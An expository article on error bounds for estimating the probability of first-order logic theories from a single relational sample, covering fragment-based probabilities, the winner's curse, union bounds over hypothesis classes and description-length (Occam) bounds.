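# Choosing a theory and estimating its probability from the same data: error bounds from class size and from VC dimension

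## What does it mean to estimate the probability of a theory from one sample?

Statistical relational learning is a branch of machine learning that works with data about individuals and the relations between them, such as who is friends with whom on a social network or which gene regulates which. A learner, whether a person or a program, often finds a set of general rules and wants to know how often they hold. Usually the learner has picked the rules because they fit the data and then measures their success rate on the same data, which overstates how often they hold. In *VC-Dimension Based Generalization Bounds for Relational Learning*, Kuželka, Wang and Schockaert (2018) proved limits on the resulting error that can apply even when the learner had infinitely many sets of rules to choose from. To understand these limits, we first need to know what it means for a set of rules to have a probability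 when there is only one network to look at.

### Sentences and structures

The rules are sentences of first-order logic, which are built from predicates. A one-place predicate stands for a property, such as smoking, and a two-place predicate stands for a relation, such as being a friend of someone. Words like "not", "and" and "if … then" join simple claims into longer ones, and the quantifiers ∀ and ∃ mean "for all" and "there is". *Classical Logic* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2000) defines a sentence as a formula with no free variables. Smokes(x) is not a sentence, because x is free and so doesn't stand for anyone in particular. ∀x Smokes(x), "everyone smokes", is a sentence, and so is ∀x∀y (Friend(x, y) ∧ Smokes(x) → Smokes(y)), "anyone with a smoker for a friend smokes". A theory is a set of such sentences, read as their conjunction, so it holds only where all of them hold.

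A sentence is true or false in a structure, which is a set of individuals with all their properties and all the relations among them. Koponen (2025), in *Domain size asymptotics for Markov logic networks*, uses the field's stock example of smokers and friends. There are three people, a, b and c, of whom a and c smoke and are friends, while b does not smoke and has no friends. The description of a structure has to be complete, so Kuželka, Wang and Schockaert treat any fact missing from the list as false. They therefore also list the individuals, because the single fact "alice smokes" means that bob does not smoke if the structure contains both alice and bob, but leaves open whether bob smokes if it contains only alice.

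In a single structure, a sentence is either true or false. "Everyone smokes" is false if one person in a million doesn't smoke, and just as false if nobody does. A learner who wants to record that a rule nearly holds needs a finer measure than true or false.

A probability can range over the members of one population or over possible worlds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* illustrates the two with examples about birds. "More than 75% of all birds fly" is about a population, so if you pick a bird at random, the chance that it flies is above 3/4. But Tweety is a single bird, who either flies or doesn't, so the probability that Tweety flies has to range over possible worlds, with Tweety flying in some and not in others. According to *From Statistical Knowledge Bases to Degrees of Belief*, a degree of belief like this one has meaning only relative to the whole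 set of worlds and a distribution over them, and is neither true nor false in any particular world.

Much work in the field assigns probabilities to possible worlds. Koponen, for instance, studies probability distributions over all the structures that a given number of individuals could form. But a learner typically has only one structure as data, which is not enough to estimate a distribution over structures. *Induction of Interpretable Possibilistic Logic Theories from Relational Data* (Kuželka, Davis and Schockaert, 2017) instead proposes taking many small pieces of the one structure and treating them as the examples.

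### Counting over fragments

A fragment of size k consists of k individuals from a structure, with everything that holds among them and nothing that involves anyone else. Inside a fragment a sentence is again simply true or false, except that "everyone" now means everyone in the fragment. The probability of a theory in a structure is then a share:

probability = (size-k fragments in which the theory holds) ÷ (all size-k fragments)

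Kuželka and colleagues illustrate this with three people. Alice and eve smoke, bob does not, and the only friendship on record is that alice is a friend of bob. With fragments of one person, "everyone smokes" holds for alice and for eve and fails for bob, so its probability is 2/3. With fragments of two there are again three cases:

| Fragment | "Everyone smokes" | "Someone is a friend of someone" | Both together |
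|---|---|---|---|
| alice, bob | false | true | false |
| alice, eve | true | false | false |
| bob, eve | false | false | false |
| Share | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The probability of the same sentence about the same people has dropped from 2/3 to 1/3, because a pair satisfies it only if both members smoke. In a large population where 90% smoke, "everyone smokes" has a probability of about 0.81 for pairs and only 0.35 for groups of ten. Sentences that begin with "there is" become more probable as k grows, because a larger fragment is more likely to contain an example. So a probability of this kind means little unless k is given. At k = 3, the only fragment is the whole structure, so the probabilities of both sentences are just their truth values, 0 and 1.

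The last column shows why a theory needs its own count. Each sentence holds in a third of the pairs, but the theory made of both holds in none, which we couldn't have worked out from the two separate figures.

The rule "anyone with a smoker for a friend smokes" has a probability of 2/3 at k = 2 because it holds for two of the three pairs. Those two pairs contain no friends, and an "if … then" rule is true wherever its condition is not met. The rule fails for alice and bob, the only pair who are friends. In a network of a million people with a hundred friends each, about one pair in ten thousand are friends, so this rule would hold in at least 99.99% of pairs even if every friend of a smoker did not smoke.

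### The sample and the population

The population structure is the full, finite set of individuals, with all their properties and relations. The true probability of a theory is the share of the population structure's size-k fragments in which the theory holds. The learner wants to know this probability but has only a sample structure, which covers part of the population. The theory's score is the same share computed in the sample structure. The gap is the absolute difference between the score and the true probability.

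Kuželka and colleagues assume that n individuals are drawn from the population uniformly and without replacement, so that every group of n is equally likely to be the sample, and that the learner sees every property of these individuals and every relation among them. *Relational Marginal Problems* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a random subset of Facebook users and all the relations among them. Sampling with replacement would be easier to analyse, but it could put the same person into the network twice.

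Real data will often break the assumption. A program that collects users by following links from friend to friend reaches popular people too often, and a survey in which people forget to name some of their friends produces a structure that is missing real friendships. Kuželka and colleagues call the setting idealized and leave sampling that follows the shape of the network to future work. The assumption is a reasonable place to start, but the results proved from it are reliable only to the extent that the sampling satisfies it.

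Under this assumption, the score of a theory fixed in advance equals its true probability when averaged over all the samples that might have been drawn. This is because drawing n people from the population and then k people from those n is equivalent to drawing k people directly from the population, with every group of k equally likely. For example, suppose the population is alice, bob and eve, the sample is two of them, and k is 1. "Everyone smokes" scores 1/2 on alice and bob, 1 on alice and eve, and 1/2 on bob and eve. The average is 2/3, which is the true probability. However, a learner gets only one sample, and none of the three gives a score of 2/3.

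### What the probabilities are for

How much such an error matters depends on the use. One use is the relational marginal problem, which Kuželka and colleagues introduced. Here the learner has estimated the probabilities of several sentences and wants a complete distribution over the structures that some set of individuals could form. Many distributions will agree with the estimates, and the task is to find the one with maximum entropy, which is to say the one that adds the least beyond the estimates. When the sentences' probabilities are shares of fragments, the solution gives each structure Ψ a probability of the form

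P(Ψ) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁q₁(Ψ) + w₂q₂(Ψ) + …)

where qᵢ(Ψ) is the share of Ψ's fragments in which the i-th sentence holds, wᵢ is a weight, and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The result closely resembles a Markov logic network, a widely used model that attaches weights to formulas and makes a structure more probable the more often it satisfies them.

The share of size-k fragments is an appealing quantity to estimate partly because the population to be modelled may be larger than the sample. Weights fitted to a network of one size can give badly wrong results on a network of another size. Koponen points to Markov logic networks whose learned weights have almost no influence on some relevant events once the domain is large, and *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network* (2026) also addresses whether a probability learned on n individuals carries over to m. A share of size-k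 fragments is at least the same kind of quantity in a sample of a thousand and in a population of a billion, but the estimates still need adjusting before they can describe a structure larger than the sample. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of three nodes, one red, one green and one blue, all joined to one another. Every pair consists of two joined nodes of different colours. No four-node structure can have this property, because two of its nodes would have to share one of the three colours.

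The other use is reasoning with rules that have exceptions. *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics* (Juba, 2012) uses Leslie Valiant's notion of a (1 − ε)-valid rule, which is one that holds with probability at least 1 − ε on an example drawn from the distribution of interest. *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains* (Kuželka, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies the idea to networks, where the learner uses a theory to fill in missing facts about a second sample. If the theory holds in a fragment, valid deduction from that fragment's true facts cannot produce a false conclusion about its members. Mistakes made within fragments can therefore occur only in fragments where the theory fails, so knowing the theory's true probability helps to bound the number of mistakes.

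Longer chains of deduction are more dangerous. Kuželka and colleagues give the example of a million individuals, exactly one of whom has some rare property, and the rule that if anyone has the property then everyone does. The rule holds in 99.9998% of pairs of individuals, but applying it to the one individual who has the property produces 999,999 false conclusions.

### How far off a score can be

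For either use, the learner needs to know how large the gap might be. An error bound with confidence 1 − δ guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, the gap is smaller than some stated ε. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, so in the long run at most one sample in twenty would have a gap of ε or more. Once the sample is drawn, the gap is a fixed number, and the learner cannot tell from the bound whether it is below ε.

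A score and a true probability both lie between 0 and 1, so they cannot differ by more than 1. A bound that allows a gap of 1 or more therefore rules nothing out, and is called vacuous. A bound of 3 on the probability of a bad sample is also vacuous, because no probability exceeds 1. The score may still be an excellent estimate when the bound is vacuous, but the bound gives no reason to think so.

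For a single theory fixed before the draw, whose sentences name no particular individual, Kuželka and colleagues proved that

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2mε²)

Here m, the effective sample size, is n/k rounded down, which is how many fragments of size k fit into the sample without sharing an individual. The formula has the same form as Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result for the average of m independent observations that lie between 0 and 1. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives the bound in its more useful form:

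ε = √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

For a sample of 1,000 people, fragments of two people (so m = 500) and 95% confidence, the error bound is √(ln(2/0.05)/1,000) ≈ √0.00369 ≈ 0.061. A theory that scores 0.90 on this sample has, with 95% confidence, a true probability between about 0.84 and 0.96. The score uses all 499,500 different pairs in the sample, but the formula uses m = 500.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the bound only from 0.061 to 0.073, because δ sits inside a logarithm. Halving the bound takes four times as many people, and reducing it to 0.01 at 95% confidence would take almost 37,000. Larger fragments loosen the bound, since with groups of ten the same 1,000 people give m = 100 and a bound of 0.136. The bound does not depend on the size of the population, so it is 0.061 for both a town and a network of a billion users. If the sample is alice, bob and eve and k is 2,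 then m is 1 and the bound is 1.36, which is vacuous. Adding a fourth person reduces it to 0.96, which is no longer vacuous but is still too large to be useful.

A margin of 0.061 is decent for the theory "everyone smokes" but far too large for the rule about friends of smokers in the sparse network described above. The rule's true probability there is at least 0.9999 however friends behave, so an estimate with this margin cannot distinguish a rule that always works among friends from one that never does.

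The bound also requires that the choice of theory not depend on which 1,000 people are sampled. If a learner looks at the sample first and then picks the theory that scores best on it, this bound for a fixed theory no longer applies.

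## Why does a theory score too well on the data that chose it?

Suppose a learner samples 20 people from a very large population and has 1,000 theories to choose from. Under each theory, everyone has some particular property. In fact, half the population has each property, and having one tells you nothing about having another. If each fragment is one person, the sample amounts to 20 independent fragments. Each theory is true in any one fragment with probability 1/2, so its true probability is 0.5. The learner doesn't know this and picks the theory with the highest score.

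There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely patterns of true and false over 20 people, and 6,196 of them contain at least 16 trues. A given theory therefore has about a 0.59% chance of holding in 16 or more of the 20 fragments. The chance that all 1,000 theories hold in fewer than 16 is (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%, so the best theory holds in at least 16 with a probability of about 99.7%.

| Fragments in which the theory holds | One given theory | Best of 1,000 |
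|---|---|---|
| 16 or more | 0.59% | 99.7% |
| 17 or more | 0.13% | 72% |
| 18 or more | 0.02% | 18% |
| 19 or more | 0.002% | 2% |

The best score is about 0.85 on average, so the learner typically reports that a theory holds for about 85% of the population when it holds for half. On 20 newly sampled people, the same theory would score 0.5 on average.

Seldin (2026), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, compares choosing a theory by its score to choosing an archer for a competition by giving every candidate one trial shot. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by accident and be chosen. A theory's score reflects both its true probability and chance variation in the data, so picking the highest score favours theories that were lucky. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*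 (2024) points out that it is worst when there are many close competitors.

On average, a learner who picks the theory with the highest score either overestimates its true probability or gets it right. On every sample, the highest score is at least as high as the score of the truly best theory. That theory is the same on every sample, so its score averages out to its true probability. The highest score must therefore average at least this much, and the theory the learner picks cannot have a higher true probability than the best one.

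Even a single candidate's score can be inflated if the learner accepts the candidate only when it scores well. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives an example from AI systems that test proposed changes and keep the ones that seem to help. The proposed change does harm of size e, the measurement error is normally distributed with standard deviation e, and the system accepts the change only if the measured effect is positive. The measurements behind accepted changes then show an average gain of about 0.53e, which is about 1.53e too high because the true effect is a loss of e.

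### The premise that fails

For 20 independent fragments and 95% confidence, the bound for a fixed theory is √(ln(2/0.05)/40) ≈ 0.304. Every theory in the example has a true probability of 0.5, so its gap exceeds the bound only if it holds in at least 17 fragments or at most 3. The chance of this for any given theory is 0.26%, well within the 5% that the bound allows. But the learner picks the best-scoring of the 1,000 theories, which holds in 17 or more fragments on 72% of samples, so the bound usually fails for the theory the learner picks.

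A smaller example shows how both can be true. Twenty people live in a village, each with a different job, and the learner samples one of them. There are twenty theories, "everyone is a baker", "everyone is a smith" and so on, each with a true probability of 1/20. "Everyone is a baker" scores 1 if the learner samples the baker and 0 otherwise, so its gap is 0.95 on one of the twenty possible samples and 0.05 on the other nineteen. The same goes for the other theories, so each has a gap of only 0.05 with 95% probability. But a learner who picks the highest-scoring theory always picks the one that matches the sampled person's job, so the chosen theory's gap is 0.95 whichever person is sampled.

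Each of the twenty theories has a different misleading sample, and every possible sample is misleading about one of them. Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi explain the general problem in *Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*. For each fixed function, the bound holds on a set of samples with probability at least 1 − δ. But this set can differ from function to function, so on the observed sample the bound may hold for only some of the functions. Picking by score makes the learner more likely to choose a function for which the bound fails.

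The false premise is that the theory does not depend on the sample. If the learner fixes the theory beforehand, the people in the sample are no different, for that theory, from anyone else in the population. Seldin calls sampled and new cases exchangeable in this situation. They stop being exchangeable once the learner picks the theory by its score, because swapping a sampled person for a new one could change the pick. In the village, every theory has an average score of 0.05, but the average score of the chosen theory is 1.

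If the class of theories is rich enough, a theory's score on the data can exceed its true probability by almost 1. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) gives the example of a classifier that memorises the label of every training case and answers "1" to everything else. It makes no mistakes on the training data and is wrong on half of all new cases. A learner can do something similar with first-order theories. Suppose the data record 30 yes-or-no properties for each person, and no two people in a population of a million have the same combination. After sampling 20 people, the learner lists their combinations and proposes the theory that everyone has one of them. This theory names no individual and scores 1 on the sample, but its true probability is 20 in a million.

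### From one theory to the largest gap

The standard remedy, which Kuželka and colleagues also use, is to bound a different quantity. Before seeing any data, the learner writes down a hypothesis class, meaning the set of all the theories that might be chosen. On any given sample, every theory in the class has some gap, and one of these gaps is the largest. The chosen theory is in the class, so its gap cannot be larger than that. This holds on every sample, with no assumption about how the learner chose. So whenever the chosen theory's gap reaches ε, the largest gap reaches ε too, and therefore

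P(gap of the chosen theory ≥ ε) ≤ P(largest gap over the class ≥ ε)

The largest gap, on the right-hand side, depends on the class, the population and the sample, but not on which theory is chosen. The class and the population are fixed before the sample is drawn, so the argument no longer needs the premise that failed. A bound on the largest gap is called a uniform bound. The simplest way to prove one is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their chances.

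In the example with 1,000 theories, the largest gap is below 0.45 on 96% of samples. (The learner could not calculate this, because it requires knowing that every true probability is 0.5.) For a single theory fixed in advance, the corresponding figure is 0.25. Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, describes a uniform bound as making explicit the effect of fitting and evaluating on the same sample, which here is to widen the margin from 0.25 to 0.45. If the best theory holds in 17 of the 20 fragments, the learner can conclude from the wider margin only that its true probability is above 0.40, which is correct because the true probability is 0.5.

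The inequality holds for any method of choosing within the class. The learner might take the highest score, prefer short theories, or try theories one at a time and let each result suggest the next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues note in *Guilt Free Data Reuse* that if a sample is large enough to guarantee accuracy for every function in a class, it doesn't matter whether the analyst chose among them based on earlier results. The guarantee even covers someone who knows all the true probabilities and deliberately picks the theory with the largest gap. For that person the two sides of the inequality are equal, but for most learners the left-hand side is smaller, sometimes by a lot.

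### Where the uniform bound is too strict

Suppose a learner picks one of the same 1,000 theories at random and uses the sample only to estimate that theory's probability. The choice does not depend on the data, so the bound for a fixed theory applies. The uniform bound also holds, but it is wider than necessary.

Many real learners fall between picking a theory at random and picking the one with the top score. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) measures how far the choice depends on the scores by the mutual information I between the two, which is zero when they are independent. Russo and Zou prove that the average overestimate is at most σ√(2I), where σ describes how much a single score varies from sample to sample. In the example, σ is about 0.11 and I is at most ln 1,000, so the average overestimate is at most 0.42. The actual value is about 0.35. If the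 learner instead picks at random among the 100 best-scoring theories, I is at most ln 10 and the bound drops to 0.24.

The winning theory's score is also less inflated when the other theories are much worse. Suppose one of the 1,000 theories has a true probability of 0.99 and the rest are still at 0.5. The good theory will then have the highest score on at least 96% of samples, so luck has little effect on the choice. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* proposes a correction that is smaller when the winner has fewer close competitors. A uniform bound doesn't shrink in this case, because it has to hold for every theory in the class, including those the learner would almost never pick.

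Choosing also matters little when the theories are nearly the same. For example, if one person in 20,000 is between the ages that separate "everyone is over 30" from "everyone is at least a day over 30", a sample of 20 will distinguish the two theories about once in a thousand draws. If 1,000 theories all hold in exactly the same fragments, they have the same score and the same gap. The largest gap is then the gap of any one of them, so the bound for a fixed theory covers it. Using the largest gap therefore loses nothing, but adding up the theories' separate chances of being misleading makes the bound looser than necessary, because it counts the same unlucky samples 1,000 times.

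Mania, Miller and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, using 66 image classifiers built for ImageNet, a standard benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. With 50,000 test images, adding up each model's chance of a misleading score guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured accuracies of about 257,000 models are all within one percentage point of the truth. Taking the similarity into account raised that number of models about fourfold. The number of theories in a class is therefore a poor guide to how far selection can mislead, which depends instead on what Seldin calls the "richness" of the set.

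### Why the class has to come before the data

Suppose the learner in the village commits in advance to a class with one theory, "everyone is a baker", then meets the smith and adds "everyone is a smith". If both theories had been in the class from the start, the chance that either would have a gap of 0.95 would be 1/10. But a learner who adds a theory to match whoever is sampled will always have a theory with a gap of 0.95. If the learner had met the teacher, the added theory would have been "everyone is a teacher". The largest gap over a class that changes with the sample therefore has the same problem as the gap of a chosen theory.

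Repairing the argument requires a class that includes every theory the learner would have added on any possible sample. In the village, that means all twenty theories. Foster, Kale and colleagues (2019) discuss this repair in *Hypothesis Set Stability and Generalization* and warn that the combined class can be so rich that the bound becomes uninformative. For the learner who copied out 20 descriptions, the class would need a theory for every set of 20 descriptions the sample could have contained, and 30 yes-or-no properties allow about a billion descriptions.

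This means that a learner can test few theories and still need a bound that covers many. Russo and Zou imagine an analyst who has the weights of 1,000 people at three times and the activity of 2,000 of their genes. After looking at some averages, he chooses one of the three possible weight changes to study. He then drops the half of the genes that show little activity, and reports the gene that correlates best with the weight change. He has computed only 1,000 correlations, but with different data he might have reported any of 6,000, one for each pairing of a gene with a weight change.

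Removing theories after seeing the data also leads to error if the learner then uses a bound for the smaller class. If the learner discards the 999 theories that scored worse and applies the bound for a fixed theory to the best one, the bound again fails on 72% of samples. Dwork and colleagues cite a simulation by Freedman in which the analyst fits an equation, drops the variables that look unimportant and refits it to the same data. The second fit shows significant relationships even when there are none. Narrowing the class is safe if the learner keeps using the bound for the original class, because that class contains all the remaining theories.

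Foster and colleagues also prove bounds for classes that vary only slightly with the sample. They require that when one data point changes, every function in the old class has a counterpart in the new class whose loss is nearly the same on every possible case. This is useful for functions whose losses can differ slightly. But a theory is either true or false in a fragment, so if two theories disagree on a fragment, their losses there differ by 1. Theories whose losses are nearly the same on every fragment must therefore agree on all of them, so the condition does not allow a class of theories to change.

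## What does a bound that counts the theories guarantee, and when does it say nothing?

Once the learner has fixed a hypothesis class, bounding the largest gap takes two steps. For any single theory in the class, the chance of a gap of ε or more is at most 2 exp(−2mε²), where m is the effective sample size. The union bound then adds up these chances. If the class contains |H| theories, the sum has |H| equal terms, so

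P(largest gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

ε = √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

This is the bound for a fixed theory with ln|H| added. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, derives the same formula for classifiers tested on independent cases and attributes the ln|H| term to searching over the class. You can also think of δ as a total risk that the learner divides equally among the theories, giving each a share of δ/|H|. The shares are tiny when the class is large, but the chance of a gap larger than ε falls so quickly as ε grows that a modest increase in ε keeps each theory's risk within its share.

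Rules that mention numbers form very large classes. There are infinitely many theories of the form "everyone is more than t years old" if t can be any real number. But a computer typically stores t in 64 binary digits, which leaves at most 2⁶⁴ theories, or about 18 billion billion. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, call this the "discretization trick" and suggest using it to estimate roughly how much data an infinite class requires. Each stored constant adds 64 × ln 2 ≈ 44.4 to ln|H|.

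The table uses the running example of 1,000 people, fragments of two people (so m = 500) and 95% confidence.

| Hypothesis class | ln\|H\| | Error bound | People needed for a bound of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One theory | 0 | 0.061 | 370 |
| 1,000 theories | 6.9 | 0.10 | 1,060 |
| 1 million theories | 13.8 | 0.13 | 1,750 |
| One 64-bit constant | 44.4 | 0.22 | 4,800 |
| Ten 64-bit constants | 444 | 0.67 | 44,700 |
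| 23 64-bit constants | 1,020 | 1.01 | 102,400 |

Choosing among a million theories widens the margin about as much as throwing away four fifths of the sample would for a single theory. With 22 constants the bound is 0.99, and with 23 it exceeds 1 and so guarantees nothing.

When the bound is not vacuous, the learner can also use it to compare theories. With 95% confidence, every one of the million scores is within 0.13 of that theory's true probability. So if one theory scores 0.90 and another 0.60, the learner can conclude that the first holds more often, because its true probability is above 0.76 and the other's is below 0.74.

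The theory with the highest score also cannot be much worse than the best theory in the class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove this by applying the margin twice. The chosen theory's true probability is at most about 0.13 below its score. Its score is at least as high as the best theory's score, which is at most about 0.13 below the best theory's true probability. The chosen theory's true probability is therefore less than 0.27 below the best theory's.

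The union bound does not assume that the theories are independent, and when they are, it overstates the chance of a large gap only slightly. In the earlier example of 1,000 unrelated properties and 20 people, each theory has a 0.004% chance of a gap of 0.45 or more. These chances add up to 4.0%, and the actual chance that at least one theory has such a gap is 3.9%. The formula gives a margin of 0.51, rather than 0.45, because the exponential overstates each theory's chance.

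### From scores to false conclusions

In *PAC-Reasoning in Relational Domains*, Kuželka and colleagues used class size to bound the number of mistakes a learner makes when reasoning with a chosen theory. The learner uses the theory to deduce missing facts about a second sample of u people from the same population.

Ordinary deduction can go badly wrong here, as it did with the rule that if anyone has a rare property then everyone does. Suppose a million people stand in a line and only the first has the property. The rule "if someone has the property, so does the next person in line" fails only for the first two people. But a learner who keeps applying it will conclude that everyone in the line has the property, and will be wrong about 999,999 people, as with the earlier rule.

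Kuželka and colleagues therefore restrict the learner to what they call k-entailment. A theory k-entails a conclusion if the conclusion follows from the theory and the known facts about some group of at most k people, which must include everyone the conclusion mentions. The known facts about the group must also be consistent with the theory. In the line of people, a learner restricted to k = 2 still wrongly concludes that the second person has the property. But it cannot use that conclusion to infer that the third person has it too, because the conclusion is not a known fact, so the number of mistakes falls from 999,999 to one. The restriction doesn't help with the original rule, where the one person who has the property forms a pair with each of the others, and each pair produces a mistake.

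With this restriction, the learner can count possible mistakes. Every false conclusion comes from a group of k people in which the theory fails. There are at most uᵏ groups, and each can produce at most kᵃ false conclusions about a given predicate, where a is 1 for a property and 2 for a relation between two people. If the theory fails in a share q of the population's fragments, the expected number of false conclusions in the second sample is at most

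q · uᵏ · kᵃ

The learner does not know q, so Kuželka and colleagues prove two limits on it, each of which holds for the whole class with probability at least 1 − δ. For theories that never fail in the first sample,

q ≤ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / m

and for any theory in the class,

q ≤ 1 − score + √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

Both contain ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2/δ) because only an overestimate of the theory's probability matters here.

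With a million theories and the running example's sample, a theory that never fails in the sample has a failure rate q of at most 0.034 in the population, whereas the general formula would allow 0.130. The first limit is much smaller because it only has to exclude one kind of accident, in which a theory that fails in a share q of the population's fragments holds in all m independent fragments of the sample. The chance of this is (1 − q)ᵐ, which is at most exp(−mq). The exponent contains q where the general bound has ε², so doubling the data halves this limit, while halving the general margin takes four times as much data.

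The advantage disappears for very large classes. With six stored constants, the general formula gives a smaller limit than the one for theories that never fail, and with 12 the latter passes 1. This happens because exp(−mq) is a poor approximation to (1 − q)ᵐ when q is large. The exact expression gives a limit that is always below 1, but with 23 constants it is 0.87, which is hardly more useful.

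A small q does not guarantee few mistakes. With the limit of 0.034 and k = 2, the expected number of false conclusions about who smokes is at most 0.034 × 2u². This is about 7 for a second sample of ten people, but from 15 people onwards it exceeds the number of people and so rules nothing out. The bound is more informative for conclusions about relations. For who is a friend of whom, it is 0.034 × 4u², or about 13% of all u² possible statements, however large the second sample is.

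Kuželka and colleagues point out that this agrees with earlier experiments, in which classical reasoning worked well when there was little evidence about the new cases but did worse than other methods when there was more. They also propose a voting rule, where the learner accepts a conclusion only if enough different groups support it. With voting, the limit on the share of false conclusions no longer grows with u, but the learner draws fewer conclusions.

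### When the class is infinite

All these formulas contain ln|H|, so none of them gives a finite margin for an infinite class. This happens because they divide δ equally among the theories. With infinitely many theories, equal positive shares add up to more than δ, and if each share is zero, the formula for a fixed theory requires an infinite margin.

Theories that hold in exactly the same fragments have the same gap, so the learner needs to count only one of them. Because the population is finite, only finitely many theories can differ on it, as Kuželka and colleagues note in the paper on VC dimension. In a population of N people, the infinitely many age theories reduce to at most N + 1, because changing t matters only when t passes someone's age. But the learner typically does not know the size of the population and so cannot use this number in the formula.

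For the age theories, a safe overestimate of the population's size would be enough. If the population contains at most 8 billion people, ln|H| is at most 22.8 and the bound is 0.16. This works only because the age theories differ from one another in so few ways. A class at the other extreme can produce every pattern of true and false on the population's pairs. It contains 2 to the power N(N − 1)/2 different theories, and the bound is then above 1 even if the learner knows N, and even if the learner has sampled the entire population, when every gap is zero. The learner needs to know how the number of patterns grows with the number of cases, and VC dimension gives a limit on that growth.

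### When the class is finite but too large

A finite class gives a bound below 1 only if ln|H| is less than 2m − ln(2/δ), which is about 996 in the running example. Even a class of purely logical theories, with no numbers in them, can exceed this limit. Suppose the data record 30 yes-or-no properties, and each rule lists some features of which everyone must have at least one, such as "everyone smokes or exercises or does not drink". Each property can appear in a rule, appear with "not" in front of it, or be absent, so there are 3³⁰ possible rules, or about 206 trillion. The bound is 0.19 if the learner chooses a single rule and 0.56 if it chooses a theory of ten rules, and it first exceeds 1 at 33 rules.

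A large bound is sometimes justified. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student's birthday falls on an even or an odd day. There are 2n students, and the class contains all 2²ⁿ ways of assigning "even" or "odd" to them. After drawing n students, possibly with repeats, the learner can always find an assignment that fits all of them. But at least half of the students are not in the sample, and for these the assignment is no better than a guess, so on average it is wrong for at least a quarter of all students despite making no mistakes on the sample. The formula for this class gives a margin of at least 0.83, which may be larger than necessary, but no calculation could justify a small margin.

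### When theories fail on the same samples

Unlike the assignments of birthdays, most of the 2⁶⁴ age theories do not differ from one another in ways that matter. On a sample of 1,000 people, they give at most 1,001 different sets of predictions, yet the union bound adds a separate term for every theory.

The bound for the age theories depends on how many binary digits the computer uses to store t. It is 0.12 with 16 digits, 0.16 with 32 and 0.22 with 64, although the people, their ages and the kind of rule are the same. If the data give ages in whole years, the extra digits cannot change which people satisfy a theory. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David acknowledge this dependence as a deficiency of the discretization trick.

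If the class contains too many theories that really differ, as with the birthdays, the learner needs more data or a smaller class. If the theories largely duplicate one another, a better way of counting can give a smaller bound from the same data.

### Dividing the risk unequally

The union bound can still work for an infinite class, because the shares of δ do not have to be equal. A sentence of first-order logic is a finite string of symbols. If the language has countably many symbols, meaning that one can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on, then one can also number its sentences and the theories made of finitely many sentences. The learner can then give each theory a positive share of δ, with the shares shrinking fast enough along the list that they add up to at most δ.

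Seldin calls the result the Occam's razor bound. Before seeing the data, the learner gives each theory h a weight π(h), with the weights adding up to at most 1. The theory's share of the risk is π(h)δ, and its own error bound is

ε(h) = √( (ln(1/π(h)) + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

The proof is the same as before. Each theory's gap reaches its own ε(h) with probability at most π(h)δ, and these probabilities add up to at most δ. If all |H| theories have equal weight, the formula reduces to the one that counts theories.

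Seldin suggests the weights 1/(i(i + 1)), where i is the theory's position in the list. They add up to 1 and shrink about as slowly as possible. In the running example, the millionth theory then has a bound of 0.18, compared with 0.13 if the list had ended at a million theories with equal weights. Theories near the top of the infinite list have smaller bounds than they would with those equal weights.

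A more natural way to set the weights is by the length of each theory's description. Suppose the learner writes every theory as a string of zeros and ones, using a code in which no theory's string is the beginning of another's. A theory whose string has L digits, or bits, gets the weight 2⁻ᴸ. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David show why these weights cannot add up to more than 1. If you toss a fair coin, write down 0 or 1 for each toss and stop when you have written some theory's complete string, you will end up with any particular string of L bits with probability 2⁻ᴸ. You can end up with only one theory, so the probabilities add up to at most 1. The error bound becomes

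ε(h) = √( (L ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2m) )

For example, a code could use sixteen symbols of four bits each and put every connective before the parts it joins, so that it is clear where each sentence ends. "Everyone smokes" takes four symbols (∀, x, Smokes, x), or 16 bits, and has a bound of 0.12. "Anyone with a smoker for a friend smokes" takes 13 symbols, or 52 bits, and has a bound of 0.20. A theory of 360 symbols has a bound above 1. The code covers infinitely many theories, but with 1,000 people the learner gets a usable bound only for the short ones.

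With these separate bounds, the learner can also choose the theory with the highest score after subtracting its error bound, instead of the one with the highest score. If "everyone smokes" scores 0.80 and the rule about friends scores 0.85, subtracting the bounds leaves guaranteed probabilities of about 0.68 and 0.65, so the learner would pick "everyone smokes". Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe this as trading a worse fit to the data for a shorter description.

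The connection between short descriptions and learning goes back to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987). They showed that a method learns efficiently if, for any set of observations, it quickly finds a hypothesis that agrees with all of them and is close to the shortest that does. They used Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, which requires the method to find, with high probability, a hypothesis that is nearly always right. The limit for theories that never fail in the sample shows why a short description helps. If the 52-bit rule about friends holds in every pair in the sample, it fails in at most 7.8% of the population's pairs. The same limit is vacuous for a theory that fits the sample perfectly but needs many more bits than there are independent fragments.

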